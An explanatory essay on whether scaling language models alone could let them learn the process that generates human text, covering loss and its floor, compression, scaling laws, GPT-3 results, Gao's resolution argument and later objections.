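# The strong-capabilities scenario: could scaling alone teach a language model the process that produces human text?

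## How a language model is trained, and what its loss measures

The strong capabilities scenario is the conjecture that language models will keep improving steadily until, past some critical size, they learn the process that generates text. Leo Gao (2021) proposed it in *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models*. The process consists of the people who write the text and whatever they can observe and model, and a model would learn it in as much detail as text can reveal. Scaling alone would then be enough to produce very capable AI, and not much more of it would be needed.

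Gao, then a member of the research collective EleutherAI, based the argument on a single number, the loss. The rest of this section explains where that number comes from.

### Tokens and training

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and a separate program called the tokenizer splits text into them. In *Intuitions on language models*, the OpenAI researcher Jason Wei (2024) illustrates the task with the words "On weekends, Dartmouth students like to" and a list of candidates running from "a" and "aardvark" past "drink" and "study" to "zucchini", each with a probability between 0 and 1. The probabilities add up to 1, so a model can raise the probability of "study" only by lowering the probability of other words.

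*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how a language model is trained. Engineers start with a neural network, usually a Transformer, whose parameters (its adjustable numbers, also called weights) are random. They run a sequence from a large body of text through the network and record the probability it assigned to each token, given the tokens before it. From these probabilities they compute a score for how badly the network predicted. They then use backpropagation to calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the score, and adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that makes the real text more likely. Nobody needs to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token at every position.

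This first stage, pretraining, produces a base model. Post-training covers everything afterwards, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored highly. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) says, roughly, that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes a broader role for reinforcement learning, which includes teaching a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. He stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training. A laboratory can therefore make a product far more useful without changing its pretraining loss.

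### Loss in numbers

Raschka explains the computation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Treat it as four tokens, and suppose a model gives the true token at each position the probability in the second column below. (The probabilities are invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic clean.)

| True token | Probability given to it | Surprise in nats (−ln p) | Surprise in bits (−log₂ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
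| I | 1/8 | 2.08 | 3 |
| really | 1/16 | 2.77 | 4 |
| like | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| chocolate | 1/4 | 1.39 | 2 |
| **Total** | 1/1024 | 6.93 | 10 |
| **Average** | | 1.73 | 2.5 |

The loss is the average in the last row, 1.73 nats per token. For a text of T tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × [ln q(x₁) + ln q(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln q(x_T | all earlier tokens)]

where q is the model's probability for the token that really came next. A nat is the unit that results from natural logarithms, and a bit the unit that results from logarithms to base two; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Only the true token's probability enters the sum. Giving it probability 1 costs nothing, giving it 0.001 costs 6.9 nats, and giving it zero would make the loss infinite. Logarithms also turn the probability of the whole sentence, a product of four fractions, into a sum that anyone can average.

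Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. It is e raised to the loss in nats, or two raised to the loss in bits. For the chocolate sentence it is about 5.7, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five or six equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) treats perplexity and cross-entropy loss as equivalent, and they are in the sense that each can be calculated from the other. Their plots look different, though, because a 0.1-nat fall in loss cuts perplexity by about 9.5 per cent, whatever the starting value. OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist, plots "log-perplexity", which is the loss itself.

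Researchers normally measure loss on held-out text, meaning text they kept out of training, because a model can score well on its training data by memorising it. For example, Cotra and Denain (2026) describe in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* how OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its base models on one fixed held-out set drawn from its own codebase.

### The floor under the loss

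Loss does not fall to zero even for a perfect predictor. Take a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The best forecast anyone can make is 90 per cent heads on every flip, and its average loss is

−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.325 nats.

If a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, a forecaster who believes it is fair has an average loss of 0.693 nats per flip. An overconfident forecaster who gives heads 99 per cent has an average loss of 0.470, because each occasional tail adds a large loss. Even a forecaster who knows the coin's exact bias has an average loss of 0.325.

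The general rule takes one line of algebra. Write p for the true probabilities and q for the model's. The expected loss is −Σ p ln q. Add and subtract Σ p ln p, and it splits in two:

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln (p/q)

The first term on the right is the loss floor. It is the entropy of the data, the randomness that remains even for someone who knows p exactly. The second term is the excess loss. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The excess loss is 0.368 nats for the believer in a fair coin and 0.144 nats for the overconfident forecaster.

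The same algebra applies to other kinds of data. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) splits the loss in the same way for models of particle jets and calls the floor the "irreducible loss". The OpenAI study *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan and colleagues, 2020) also applied the split to images, video and mathematics problems.

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) assume that text has a ground-truth distribution, which plays the same role as the coin's true bias. This distribution is how often humans would continue a given passage with each possible next word. After "I really like", people might write about chocolate, jazz or their new neighbours. No amount of intelligence would let a predictor remove that spread, but more context can narrow it. If the previous page described a visit to a sweet shop,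 chocolate becomes much more likely.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) defines a separate floor on the loss for each context length n, which is the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it. This entropy depends only on the data. A model's loss at that context length approaches the floor from above as training succeeds. The difference between a model's loss with n tokens of context and its loss with n − 1 measures how much seeing one token further back improves its predictions. A model that uses only the last few words can be close to the floor for short contexts but still well above the lower floor for long ones.

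In the coin example we were given the bias, but nobody knows p for text. Arora and Goyal point out that we can't tell from a measured loss how much of it is floor and how much is excess, and that separating them requires humans to help measure how unpredictable the text is. A loss of 1.5 nats could be 1.4 nats from chance and 0.1 from error, or 0.5 from chance and 1.0 from things the model has yet to learn. Gao's scenario is about a model reaching the floor, so someone has to estimate where the floor is.

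### Prediction as compression

A better predictor is also a better compressor, because a method called arithmetic coding can use a model's predictions to compress text. The equivalence is exact enough that Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor or, "equivalently", a predictor.

The procedure starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into one segment for each token in the vocabulary, each as long as the probability the model gives that token. It keeps the segment for the true first token, divides that segment in the same way using the model's probabilities for the second token, and continues to the end of the text. The length of the last interval is the product of the probabilities the model gave the true tokens, which for the chocolate sentence is 1/1024. Any number inside that interval identifies the sentence, and writing one down takes about log₂ 1024 = 10 bits,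 the total in the table above. Someone with the same model can recover the text by repeating the divisions and checking at each step which segment contains the number.

So the compressed length of a text is its total surprise in bits, give or take a bit or two for rounding. *Ranking LLMs by compression* (2024) averages this length over text from the true source and gets the cross-entropy, which is what pretraining minimises. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) draws the same conclusion about current training methods. The expected code length also has the same minimum as the loss. It shrinks as the model's distribution approaches the data's, and equals the data's entropy when the two match (*Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts*, 2025).

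Greene tried this with three sizes of Qwen3, a family of openly downloadable models from Alibaba, and with gzip, a standard compression program. The figures are in bits per byte of original text, and uncompressed text takes 8.

| Text | gzip | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English news from 2026 | 3.03 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical | 2.74 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
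| *Finnegans Wake* | 3.68 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.87 |

Greene chose the news and the encyclical because they appeared a year after the models, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. James Joyce's novel, written largely in an invented language, is hard for every compressor to shrink, even though it came out in 1939, long before the models.

These figures leave out the size of the model, which is needed to decompress the file. The smallest Qwen3 takes up 600 megabytes at one byte per parameter, while the news text is only one megabyte. Including the model raises the compressed size from 0.80 bits per byte of text to about 4,800. The model should be counted because otherwise a "decompressor" that contained the whole text could shrink it to nothing. Counted this way, Greene's smallest model would need a text of about 2.9 gigabytes to beat an ordinary compression program.

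One way to avoid this problem is to let the model learn while it compresses. Sender and receiver start from the same initial parameters and update them identically after each batch of text, so the sender never has to transmit the learned parameters. The size of the compressed file is then the loss summed over the whole of training, which is the area under the loss curve. In *tufazip*, He (2026) used this method with a Transformer of 163 million parameters, starting from a small pretrained network stored in 4.33 megabytes. It compressed one billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.39 megabytes, including the starting network and the decoder. Gzip compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 322 megabytes, according to the CoRecursive podcast episode *The Hutter Prize*.

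### When two loss figures do not compare

In Greene's table, the largest Qwen3 model's loss in bits per byte is more than three times as high on *Finnegans Wake* as on the encyclical. The model is the same in both cases, so the text accounts for the whole difference. Interpreting a loss figure therefore requires knowing which text it was measured on.

The loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. Suppose another tokenizer cuts "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and a model gives the two pieces together the same probability of 1/4. The sentence's total loss is still 6.93 nats, but it is now averaged over five tokens instead of four, so the loss per token drops from 1.73 to 1.39 with no improvement in prediction. Measuring loss in bits per byte corrects for the tokenizer, though not for differences between texts. The sentence has 23 bytes and a total loss of 10 bits, which gives 0.43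 bits per byte under either tokenizer.

This problem can arise even within a single company's series. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) relays a worry that OpenAI's published figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which generally means that a text is split into fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to guess. Without a correction, the later models would look worse than they are.

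Loss figures can't be used to rank models from different companies, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports a loss of 0.313 for Anthropic's Claude 1, from March 2023, and 0.904 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024. Claude 1 was not the better predictor, despite its lower loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared.

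Comparing models' losses on the same text can still mislead if the models were trained on different data. A model trained mostly on news, for example, has an advantage on news text. Patel and Han (2026) had this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, where they trained small models on corpora from different years. They therefore compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss, even though the results were noisier.

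### What scaling enlarges

"Scaling" means increasing the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computing power used for training. Greene's three Qwen3 models differ mainly in number of parameters, and the loss on the news text falls by a quarter from the 0.6-billion-parameter model to the 14-billion-parameter one. Patel and Han put the training corpus of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at about 9 billion tokens, and speak of hundreds of trillions for today's largest runs.

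The computing power needed for training depends on the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of training text. A model that used a trillion parameters on every token would therefore reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. 凤凰网 reports, citing Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶.

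Loss can also fall without any scaling, through cleaner text or a better network design. Patel and Han estimate that between 2019 and 2025 improved data made a small training budget 12 times as effective, and improved models made it 3.7 times as effective. Scaling in the strict sense keeps the recipe the same and increases the size of the network, the amount of training text and the amount of computation. These three quantities have to grow roughly together, since a small network cannot store everything that could be learned from a vast corpus, and a huge network trained on too little text will start to memorise it.

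## 2020: Loss falls on a smooth curve, and some conclude that scale is enough

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The paper gives a few short formulas that predict a language model's loss from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. The researchers trained Transformers of widely different sizes and fitted curves to their loss on held-out text from WebText2. This dataset contains about 20 million documents from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. Kaplan and McCandlish later helped found Anthropic.

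### Three power laws

The formulas are power laws, so a tenfold increase in one quantity multiplies the other by the same factor anywhere on the curve.

| What grows | Predicted loss (nats per token) | Range tested | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 768 to 1.5 billion | loss falls 16% |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 22 million to 23 billion | loss falls 20% |
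| Computing power, C | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | about eight orders of magnitude | loss falls 11% |

N excludes the parameters that represent the vocabulary and word positions. The unit of C is the petaflop/s-day, which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Each formula applies only when the other quantities do not limit the model's performance. The formula for computing power also assumes that engineers divide it between model size and data in the way that minimizes loss.

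The last column follows from the exponents. For computing power, 10^−0.050 is about 0.891, so a tenfold increase cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. The formula gives 2.66 nats at one petaflop/s-day, 2.37 at ten, 2.11 at a hundred and 1.88 at a thousand. The returns were predictable but small, and halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the computing power, or about a million times.

Two other findings suggested that scale mattered more than design, and that the simplest way to get a better model was to build a bigger one. When Kaplan and colleagues kept the number of parameters fixed and changed the shape of the network, even making it 40 times wider relative to its depth, the loss changed by only a few per cent. And although the models had trained only on WebText2, their loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with their loss on WebText2.

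These fits imply that an engineer with ten times the computing power should make the model about five times larger and give it only twice the data. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares a larger model to a telescope with a wider aperture, and more training to a longer exposure, since either brings out finer detail. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study recommended much more data relative to model size.

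### The point where the curves cross

In the formula for computing power, loss falls toward zero as computing power grows. It reaches 1 nat at 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days and half a nat at about 3 × 10¹⁴. But the loss floor of text is above zero, so the real curve has to flatten somewhere. Kaplan and colleagues pointed this out, though they saw no flattening in their own data.

They also noticed that their formulas would contradict each other at larger scales. The data formula gives the lowest loss a model of any size can reach after seeing D tokens. Under their recipe, the number of tokens grows with computing power C only as about C^0.26, so this limit falls as about C^−0.03. The formula for computing power has the loss falling faster, as C^−0.05. It eventually predicts a loss below the limit, which a model could reach only by learning more than its training text contains.

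Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, with 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. The obvious interpretation was that at least one formula fails by then. They also conjectured that a model at this point would have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the entropy of language, the loss floor. They called the numbers highly uncertain, by about a factor of ten in either direction. The rounded constants printed in their paper give a crossing nearer 10⁵ petaflop/s-days and 1.5 nats.

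OpenAI came close to the conjectured point within months. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model it announced in May 2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, a little over a third of the conjectured 10⁴. The trend fitted to the GPT-3 family gives a loss of about 1.73 nats at that amount of compute. This is close to the conjectured floor, though the two figures are not quite comparable because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a different mixture of text and with twice the context. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that the trend continued for two more orders of magnitude with at most a slight departure.

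Later training runs went far past the crossing point. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Training it took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, some 40 times the computation at the crossing point. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 were still falling. Those curves were measured on different text, so they can't be compared directly with 1.7 nats, but they show that progress did not stop at 10⁴ petaflop/s-days. One reason is that engineers abandoned the mix of model size and data that led to the contradiction. Llama 3.1 had fewer than half the parameters of the conjectured model and 15 times its data.

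### Adding a floor to the formula

In October 2020 Henighan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted curves that include a floor:

loss = L∞ + (C₀ / C)^α

The constant L∞ estimates the loss floor, and the second term estimates the excess loss, which shrinks as a power law. This reading assumes that an infinitely large Transformer with unlimited data would predict perfectly.

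The method worked well on images of 8 by 8 pixels. The fit to computing power put the floor at 602 nats per image, and a separate fit to the amount of data put it at 599. Models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats of that floor. For language, Henighan and colleagues fitted no constant, because they couldn't meaningfully estimate the floor even from the largest models. A curve still far above its floor looks much like a curve with no floor, so in 2020 nobody could say how much of GPT-3's loss was excess and how much was chance.

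The image experiments also weaken the conjecture about the crossing point. The same contradiction between the curves for data and computing power appeared there, even after the researchers subtracted the estimated floor, so two such curves can cross while there is still excess loss to remove. Henighan and colleagues suggested a more ordinary explanation. Larger models learn more from a single pass through the data, until they have learned all they can from it, after which the curve for computing power bends to follow the curve for data.

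Another of their results suggested that small reductions in loss near the floor could matter a lot. They took models that had learned to generate 32-by-32-pixel images and trained them further to classify photographs. The larger models kept classifying better, even at sizes where the loss on generating images had almost stopped falling. Henighan and colleagues concluded that much of the important information about an image's content lies in the "last few bits" above the floor.

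### Learning a task from the prompt

A lower loss is only useful if it brings abilities that people care about. To test whether it does, Brown and colleagues trained eight models of increasing size, ending with GPT-3, on 300 billion tokens each. They then described tasks in plain text, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples, and had each model continue the text with the answer to a new case. In this setup, known as few-shot learning, the parameters stayed fixed, so a model could adapt to the task only through what it computed from the prompt.

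One task was to remove stray symbols from a word, such as punctuation inserted between the letters of "succession". GPT-3 managed this 8 per cent of the time with only an instruction, 45 per cent with one example and 67 per cent with many. The task is artificial enough that it probably never appeared in the training text, so much of GPT-3's success must have come from the examples in the prompt. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76 per cent without examples and 86 per cent with them, against a previous record of 68 per cent. Examples in the same format lowered the smallest model's score.

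GPT-3 also got every two-digit addition right and 80 per cent of three-digit ones, while the next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit problems only about half the time. Memorising the answers can't explain much of this, since Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. Some of GPT-3's mistakes came from failing to carry a one, as if it were working through the sum. But it got only about one in ten five-digit problems right.

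GPT-3 also had some odd failures. It did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it struggled with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. No model in the series could reverse the letters of a word. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or mostly recognised tasks it had met in training. They suspected that this varied by task, with translation clearly learned in training and the word puzzles more likely learned from the prompt.

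### Branwen's scaling hypothesis

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020), an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, argued from these results that scaling could lead to general intelligence. It describes what a model has to learn at each stage of training to reduce its loss further. Branwen gives figures in bits per character, but only as illustrations.

An untrained model needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter and space occurs brings this down to about 5 bits almost at once. Spelling and punctuation bring it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together brings it below 3. At around 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, and the model begins to assign a higher probability to "Jefferson was President after Washington" than to the reverse. The model learns these patterns first because they are simple and occur on every page.

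The patterns that remain to be learned are rare and often depend on text much further back. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, reduces loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of the fact that a character in a story died ten sentences ago reduces loss by less than a thousandth as much as the easy early gains, yet any reader would notice an error about it. So the later reductions in loss are tiny, but each one requires the model to learn more about what the text describes.

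A model could in principle make these gains by memorising, but Branwen argues that this would take too much space as the data grows. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take, so at first a lookup table is the easier way to reduce the loss. The internet contains far more sums than that, though, and a table of them all would be enormous. With enough data, the general procedure takes less space than the table, and training should eventually find it. Branwen extends this argument to logic, knowledge about objects and learning itself, which would explain why GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a prompt.

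The argument ends by comparing models with people, who according to Branwen can predict text at about 0.7 bits per character. A model that is 0.4 bits worse has already learned spelling, grammar and common associations, so its remaining errors must come from passages where a person would think, such as a story about a dozen dinner guests plotting against each other. Branwen sees no grounds for denying that a model understands if it predicts every text as well as a person could. Such a model could also replace people in any job that consists of writing text. According to the strong scaling hypothesis, researchers who have an architecture that can grow need no new ideas to build such a model, only larger networks and more varied data.

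Branwen had long found this unconvincing. Even if a low enough loss required intelligence, training might never reach that loss. It might take more text than exists, or the model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 made the hypothesis more plausible to Branwen because the loss had kept falling as forecast and unexpected abilities had come with it.

### What the curves had measured

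The scaling laws describe average loss on held-out text. They don't show which patterns a model learned as its loss fell, so Branwen's claim that the last patterns learned are the ones that need reasoning is an inference. Kaplan and colleagues left to later work the question of whether a lower loss would keep improving performance on language tasks, and warned that a smooth curve could hide sudden changes in ability. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively where GPT-3's abilities would appear.

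Some evidence linked lower loss to better performance on harder problems. Henighan and colleagues trained models on generated mathematics exercises and tested them on exercises more difficult than any in the training set. Larger models had lower training loss and did better, but models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well. This supports using loss as a guide to ability, at least within one kind of problem. It also means that greater size didn't help models go beyond their training data, apart from lowering their loss.

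Branwen's essay reports that GPT-3 roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the loss fell by about a quarter. If anything, this strengthens Branwen's argument, since a smaller reduction in loss came with the same gain in ability.

The estimate of when models would match people is much weaker. Branwen assumed that GPT-3 had about twice the loss of a human, which puts people at 0.86 nats per token, and extended the curve to that value. Reaching it would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computing power, which would be available in 2027 if the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months. Branwen called the extrapolation irresponsible, and it assumes that the loss has no floor above 0.86. If Kaplan's conjectured entropy of 1.7 nats per token were right, no model or person could reach 0.86 on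 that text.

Even the gap between GPT-3 and people was uncertain. WebText2 averages 4.3 characters per token, and at that rate GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is about 0.58 bits per character, below the 0.7 Branwen gives for humans. The two figures come from different texts and methods, so this doesn't show that GPT-3 was the better predictor, but it does mean that the "missing" 0.4 bits were only an illustration.

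### Objections at the time

Halving the loss takes a million times the computing power, so cost was an obvious problem. Branwen estimated that the human-level run would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020, and that cheaper hardware and better algorithms might reduce this to $1 billion by 2038. There was also no theory to explain the curves, and Kaplan and colleagues admitted that without one it was hard to know where to trust their formulas.

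Brown and colleagues themselves expected scaling prediction alone to run into limits. The training objective gives every token the same weight, whether it is a comma or the answer to a question. A useful assistant also has to pursue goals, and predicting text may be a poor way to teach that. They suggested learning the training objective from people, adding reinforcement learning, and training on images as well. Laboratories went on to do all three, so the abilities of later products are not a clean test of whether scaling pretraining alone would have been enough.

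A deeper objection was that text leaves out most of what its writers know, and much of what they mean stays implicit. *Experience Grounds Language* (2020) therefore called for models that connect words to human experience through robots, simulated worlds and social interaction. It also argued that further scaling was the wrong path, noting that a recent doubling of model size had gained only 1.5 points on LAMBADA, a word-guessing test. Within weeks, GPT-3 beat the larger model's record by 8 points without images or robots. This counted against the forecast about scaling, but a word-guessing test can't settle whether a model knows what the words refer to.

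Branwen replied that human writing contains the missing knowledge indirectly. People write about a world where causes precede effects and objects persist when nobody is looking, so a model has to learn these regularities to predict what they write well. This argument holds only to the extent that the text would have been different if the world were different.

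## 2021: The argument that a model could learn the process behind the text

The 2020 results did not show how far the loss curves would continue, or what a model at the end of them would have learned. Gao addressed both questions in a post on the forum LessWrong on 2 June 2021. Gao belonged to EleutherAI, a collective that organised on the chat service Discord and was trying to build and release a model like GPT-3. Its members had a lot of experience with Transformers and scaling laws, and Gao wanted to write down intuitions that outsiders might not have heard.

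Gao describes the post as "mostly personal intuition and opinion" and expects experiments to prove it wrong within a year. Gao also warns that hardly any experiments support or contradict the passage on what a model represents internally. Still, Gao sees a "fairly good chance" that language models will become very capable after growing by only a few more orders of magnitude. Three orders of magnitude above GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would be 175 trillion.

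### The argument step by step

Gao doesn't number the steps, but the argument has five:

1. Text depends on the world. What people write depends on what they have seen, what they know and what they are thinking.
2. To match real text perfectly, a model would have to model everything that causes the text, as finely as the text reveals it.
3. Loss falls predictably as computing power grows, and has done so over several orders of magnitude.
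4. The fall must end somewhere, because the fitted line heads for zero and the loss floor is above zero.
5. It may end at the floor, or close to it, once models pass a critical size that laboratories can afford to reach.

If all five hold, a laboratory could build a very capable model by enlarging the ones it already has.

Some of this argument comes from a blog post of the previous August, *Building AGI Using Language Models* (Gao, 2020). Gao argued that nobody could tell the writing of a model at the loss floor from a person's, and that such a model would understand the world about as well as the average person on the internet. Because of GPT-3, Gao thought some model's loss would get close to the floor, but said nobody knew how close would be close enough.

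A footnote in the same post gives a rough way to approach the second question. Suppose someone generates N samples of L tokens each and keeps the best one. For the model to write that well every time, its loss would have to fall by about log₂(N)/L bits per token. Keeping the best of five 100-token samples corresponds to 0.023 bits, or 0.016 nats, which is less than one per cent of GPT-3's loss. By this estimate, a reduction that would barely be visible on a chart could make an obvious difference to a reader. In 2021 Gao added that the figure is only a lower bound, since a model could lower its loss by the same amount by memorising trivia.

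### Resolution

How much of the world a model must learn depends on how much the text reveals about it, which Gao calls the text's resolution. Many different states of the world could have produced the same low-resolution data, while only a few could have produced the same high-resolution data. More formally, Gao defines resolution as the amount of evidence about the universe that a reasoner who starts with none would gain by updating on the data.

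Gao's main example is a model of Wikipedia articles, which an engineer could in principle build in three ways. A text-only model would capture only the correlations between words. A second model would represent the things the articles describe, such as sunsets and Canada geese, the thoughts of the people who observe them, and how those people put their thoughts into words. A third would track the position and momentum of every particle on Earth, and so simulate the geese and the Wikipedia editors. All three would produce the same articles. For Wikipedia alone, the text-only model is the easiest to build, because people are complicated and simulating the planet is far more than the task needs.

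If tweets are added to the training data, the text-only model has to learn them almost from scratch, apart from some grammar, because they have little in common with encyclopedia articles. The model of people can reuse most of what it has learned, since people also write tweets. The particle simulation already contains the people who tweet, so it only needs a setting that includes their tweets in the output.

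With enough kinds of text, a model of people could need less capacity than a text-only model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a text-only model needs 10 units of capacity for each kind of text, while a model of people needs 100 units to represent people and 1 more for each kind of text they write. With one kind of text, the text-only model needs 10 units and the model of people needs 101. With 12 kinds the totals are 120 and 112, and with 20 they are 200 and 120. Gao expects the capacity needed by the text-only model to keep growing in this way as engineers add books, scientific data, images and video.

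Gao illustrates the same point with coin tosses. If the data record only heads or tails, it is easier to model them with a random number generator than by simulating the physics. If the data are high-definition videos of the tosses, it may be easier to simulate the coin and work out what the video should show.

Gao admits that the argument is weakened because people notice only part of what happens and write down only part of what they notice. Modeling what people think about a physical phenomenon is often much easier than modeling the phenomenon itself. A model trained on their writing could learn a common misconception about, say, why planes fly, and predict the text correctly by repeating it. To address this, Gao suggests using more data, including data that people did not produce. The post's examples are text in many languages, images, video, and artificial training text, such as ordinary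 text in simple ciphers or computer-generated mathematical proofs.

Commenters raised a further limit using Mary's Room, a philosophical thought experiment about a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen red. The puzzle is whether she learns something when she first sees it. Gao replied that if words can't convey some part of the experience, that part makes no difference to predicting people. Another commenter, Victor Levoso, objected that Mary would notice what she had learned, and it would affect her behaviour. But if it changes what she writes, text contains evidence of it, and learning it would help a model predict that text. A model can reach the loss floor without learning anything that never affects what people write.

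### Two ways the curve could end

In the weak capabilities scenario, the loss gradually starts to fall more slowly than the scaling law predicts. It may level off above the floor, or keep approaching the floor so slowly that getting close enough would take an astronomical amount of computing power. The two cases would be hard to tell apart because nobody knows exactly where the floor is. In both, models keep improving but never model the world well enough to be very useful, and researchers eventually give up and try something else.

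Gao gives several reasons why this might happen. The loss depends much more on low-order correlations than on high-order ones, so a grammatical paragraph full of false statements scores far better than a true paragraph with broken grammar. A model might use up its capacity on learning the name of every town on Earth, or on making typos as people do, before it improves at logic. Even after this stage, the remaining patterns might be too hard for the model. They depend on people and on everything people can model, which covers most of the known world, and Gao doubts that this is easy to learn. Transformers might also be unable to learn to reason, because of their architecture or the way engineers train them.

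Gao cites Steven Byrnes's *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020) for this last possibility. Byrnes argues that any architecture performs some kinds of computation extremely inefficiently. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, looks ahead using a search procedure that its engineers wrote by hand. Byrnes guesses that a general-purpose neural network that had to learn and emulate this procedure might be a million times less efficient. If human thought relies on a similar procedure, a Transformer might be able to imitate it only in familiar situations.

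Byrnes expects three problems to follow:

- Transformers would need many examples to learn a concept permanently. After reading a great deal about quantum capacitance, a concept from physics, a model could use it properly. Byrnes doubts that one good explanation in the training text would be enough, and doubts even more that a model could invent the concept.
- A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, 96 in GPT-3, which limits how much it can work out before it produces a token. A person who is stuck can think for longer.
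- Imitating one kind of computation with another may fail in unusual cases, and produce strange behaviour there.

The limit on layers is less serious when people use a model to solve problems, because the model can write out intermediate steps and runs through all its layers again for each token. It remains a problem for reaching the loss floor, because when an author worked something out in silence and wrote down only the answer, the model has to predict that answer without any written steps. Byrnes raised all these doubts with "very low confidence", and in 2023 told readers not to assume that they still reflected the author's views.

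In the strong capabilities scenario, the loss follows the scaling law down to the floor and then stops improving. Gao also included a gradual approach to the floor, provided it was fast enough for an affordable model to become very capable. Gao thought this version might be more likely for high-resolution data, which are harder to model. Either version would happen if a large enough model could learn the whole process that generates text. Gao found the prospect frightening, partly because reasoning might be the last thing such a model learned.

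The computing power needed to approach the loss floor depends on how fast the excess above it shrinks. If the excess follows a power law with exponent α, as in the formula Henighan and colleagues fitted, cutting it to a tenth takes 10^(1/α) times the computing power. That is 100 times for an exponent of 0.5, about 4.6 million times for 0.15, and 10²⁰ times for 0.05. So the same formula can describe a strong scenario or a weak one, depending on the exponent and on how small the excess has to become.

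Gao thought the strong scenario had a good chance, for three main reasons. Scaling laws had held over a wide range. People who bet that neural networks could never do something had usually lost, often within a few years, because someone found a way around the obstacle. And larger models learned more from each token of training text, although Gao would have expected them to need more text.

None of this gives much support to step 5. In both scenarios, loss falls smoothly until the curve bends, so a long smooth curve doesn't favour either. The record of failed bets is good evidence that researchers overcome obstacles, but they have often done so by inventing something new rather than making the same model larger. Better learning from each token makes larger models more attractive, but it doesn't show whether they are learning what causes the text or just more patterns in it.

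### The same output from a different mechanism

A more basic problem with Step 2 is that a perfect predictor doesn't have to model the causes of what it predicts, because two models can produce the same output in different ways. For example, the loss floor for a fair coin is 0.693 nats per flip, and a random number generator that gives heads and tails equal probability reaches it exactly, without any information about the coin's weight or spin. The same is true in Gao's own Wikipedia example, where the text-only model produces the same articles as the model of people.

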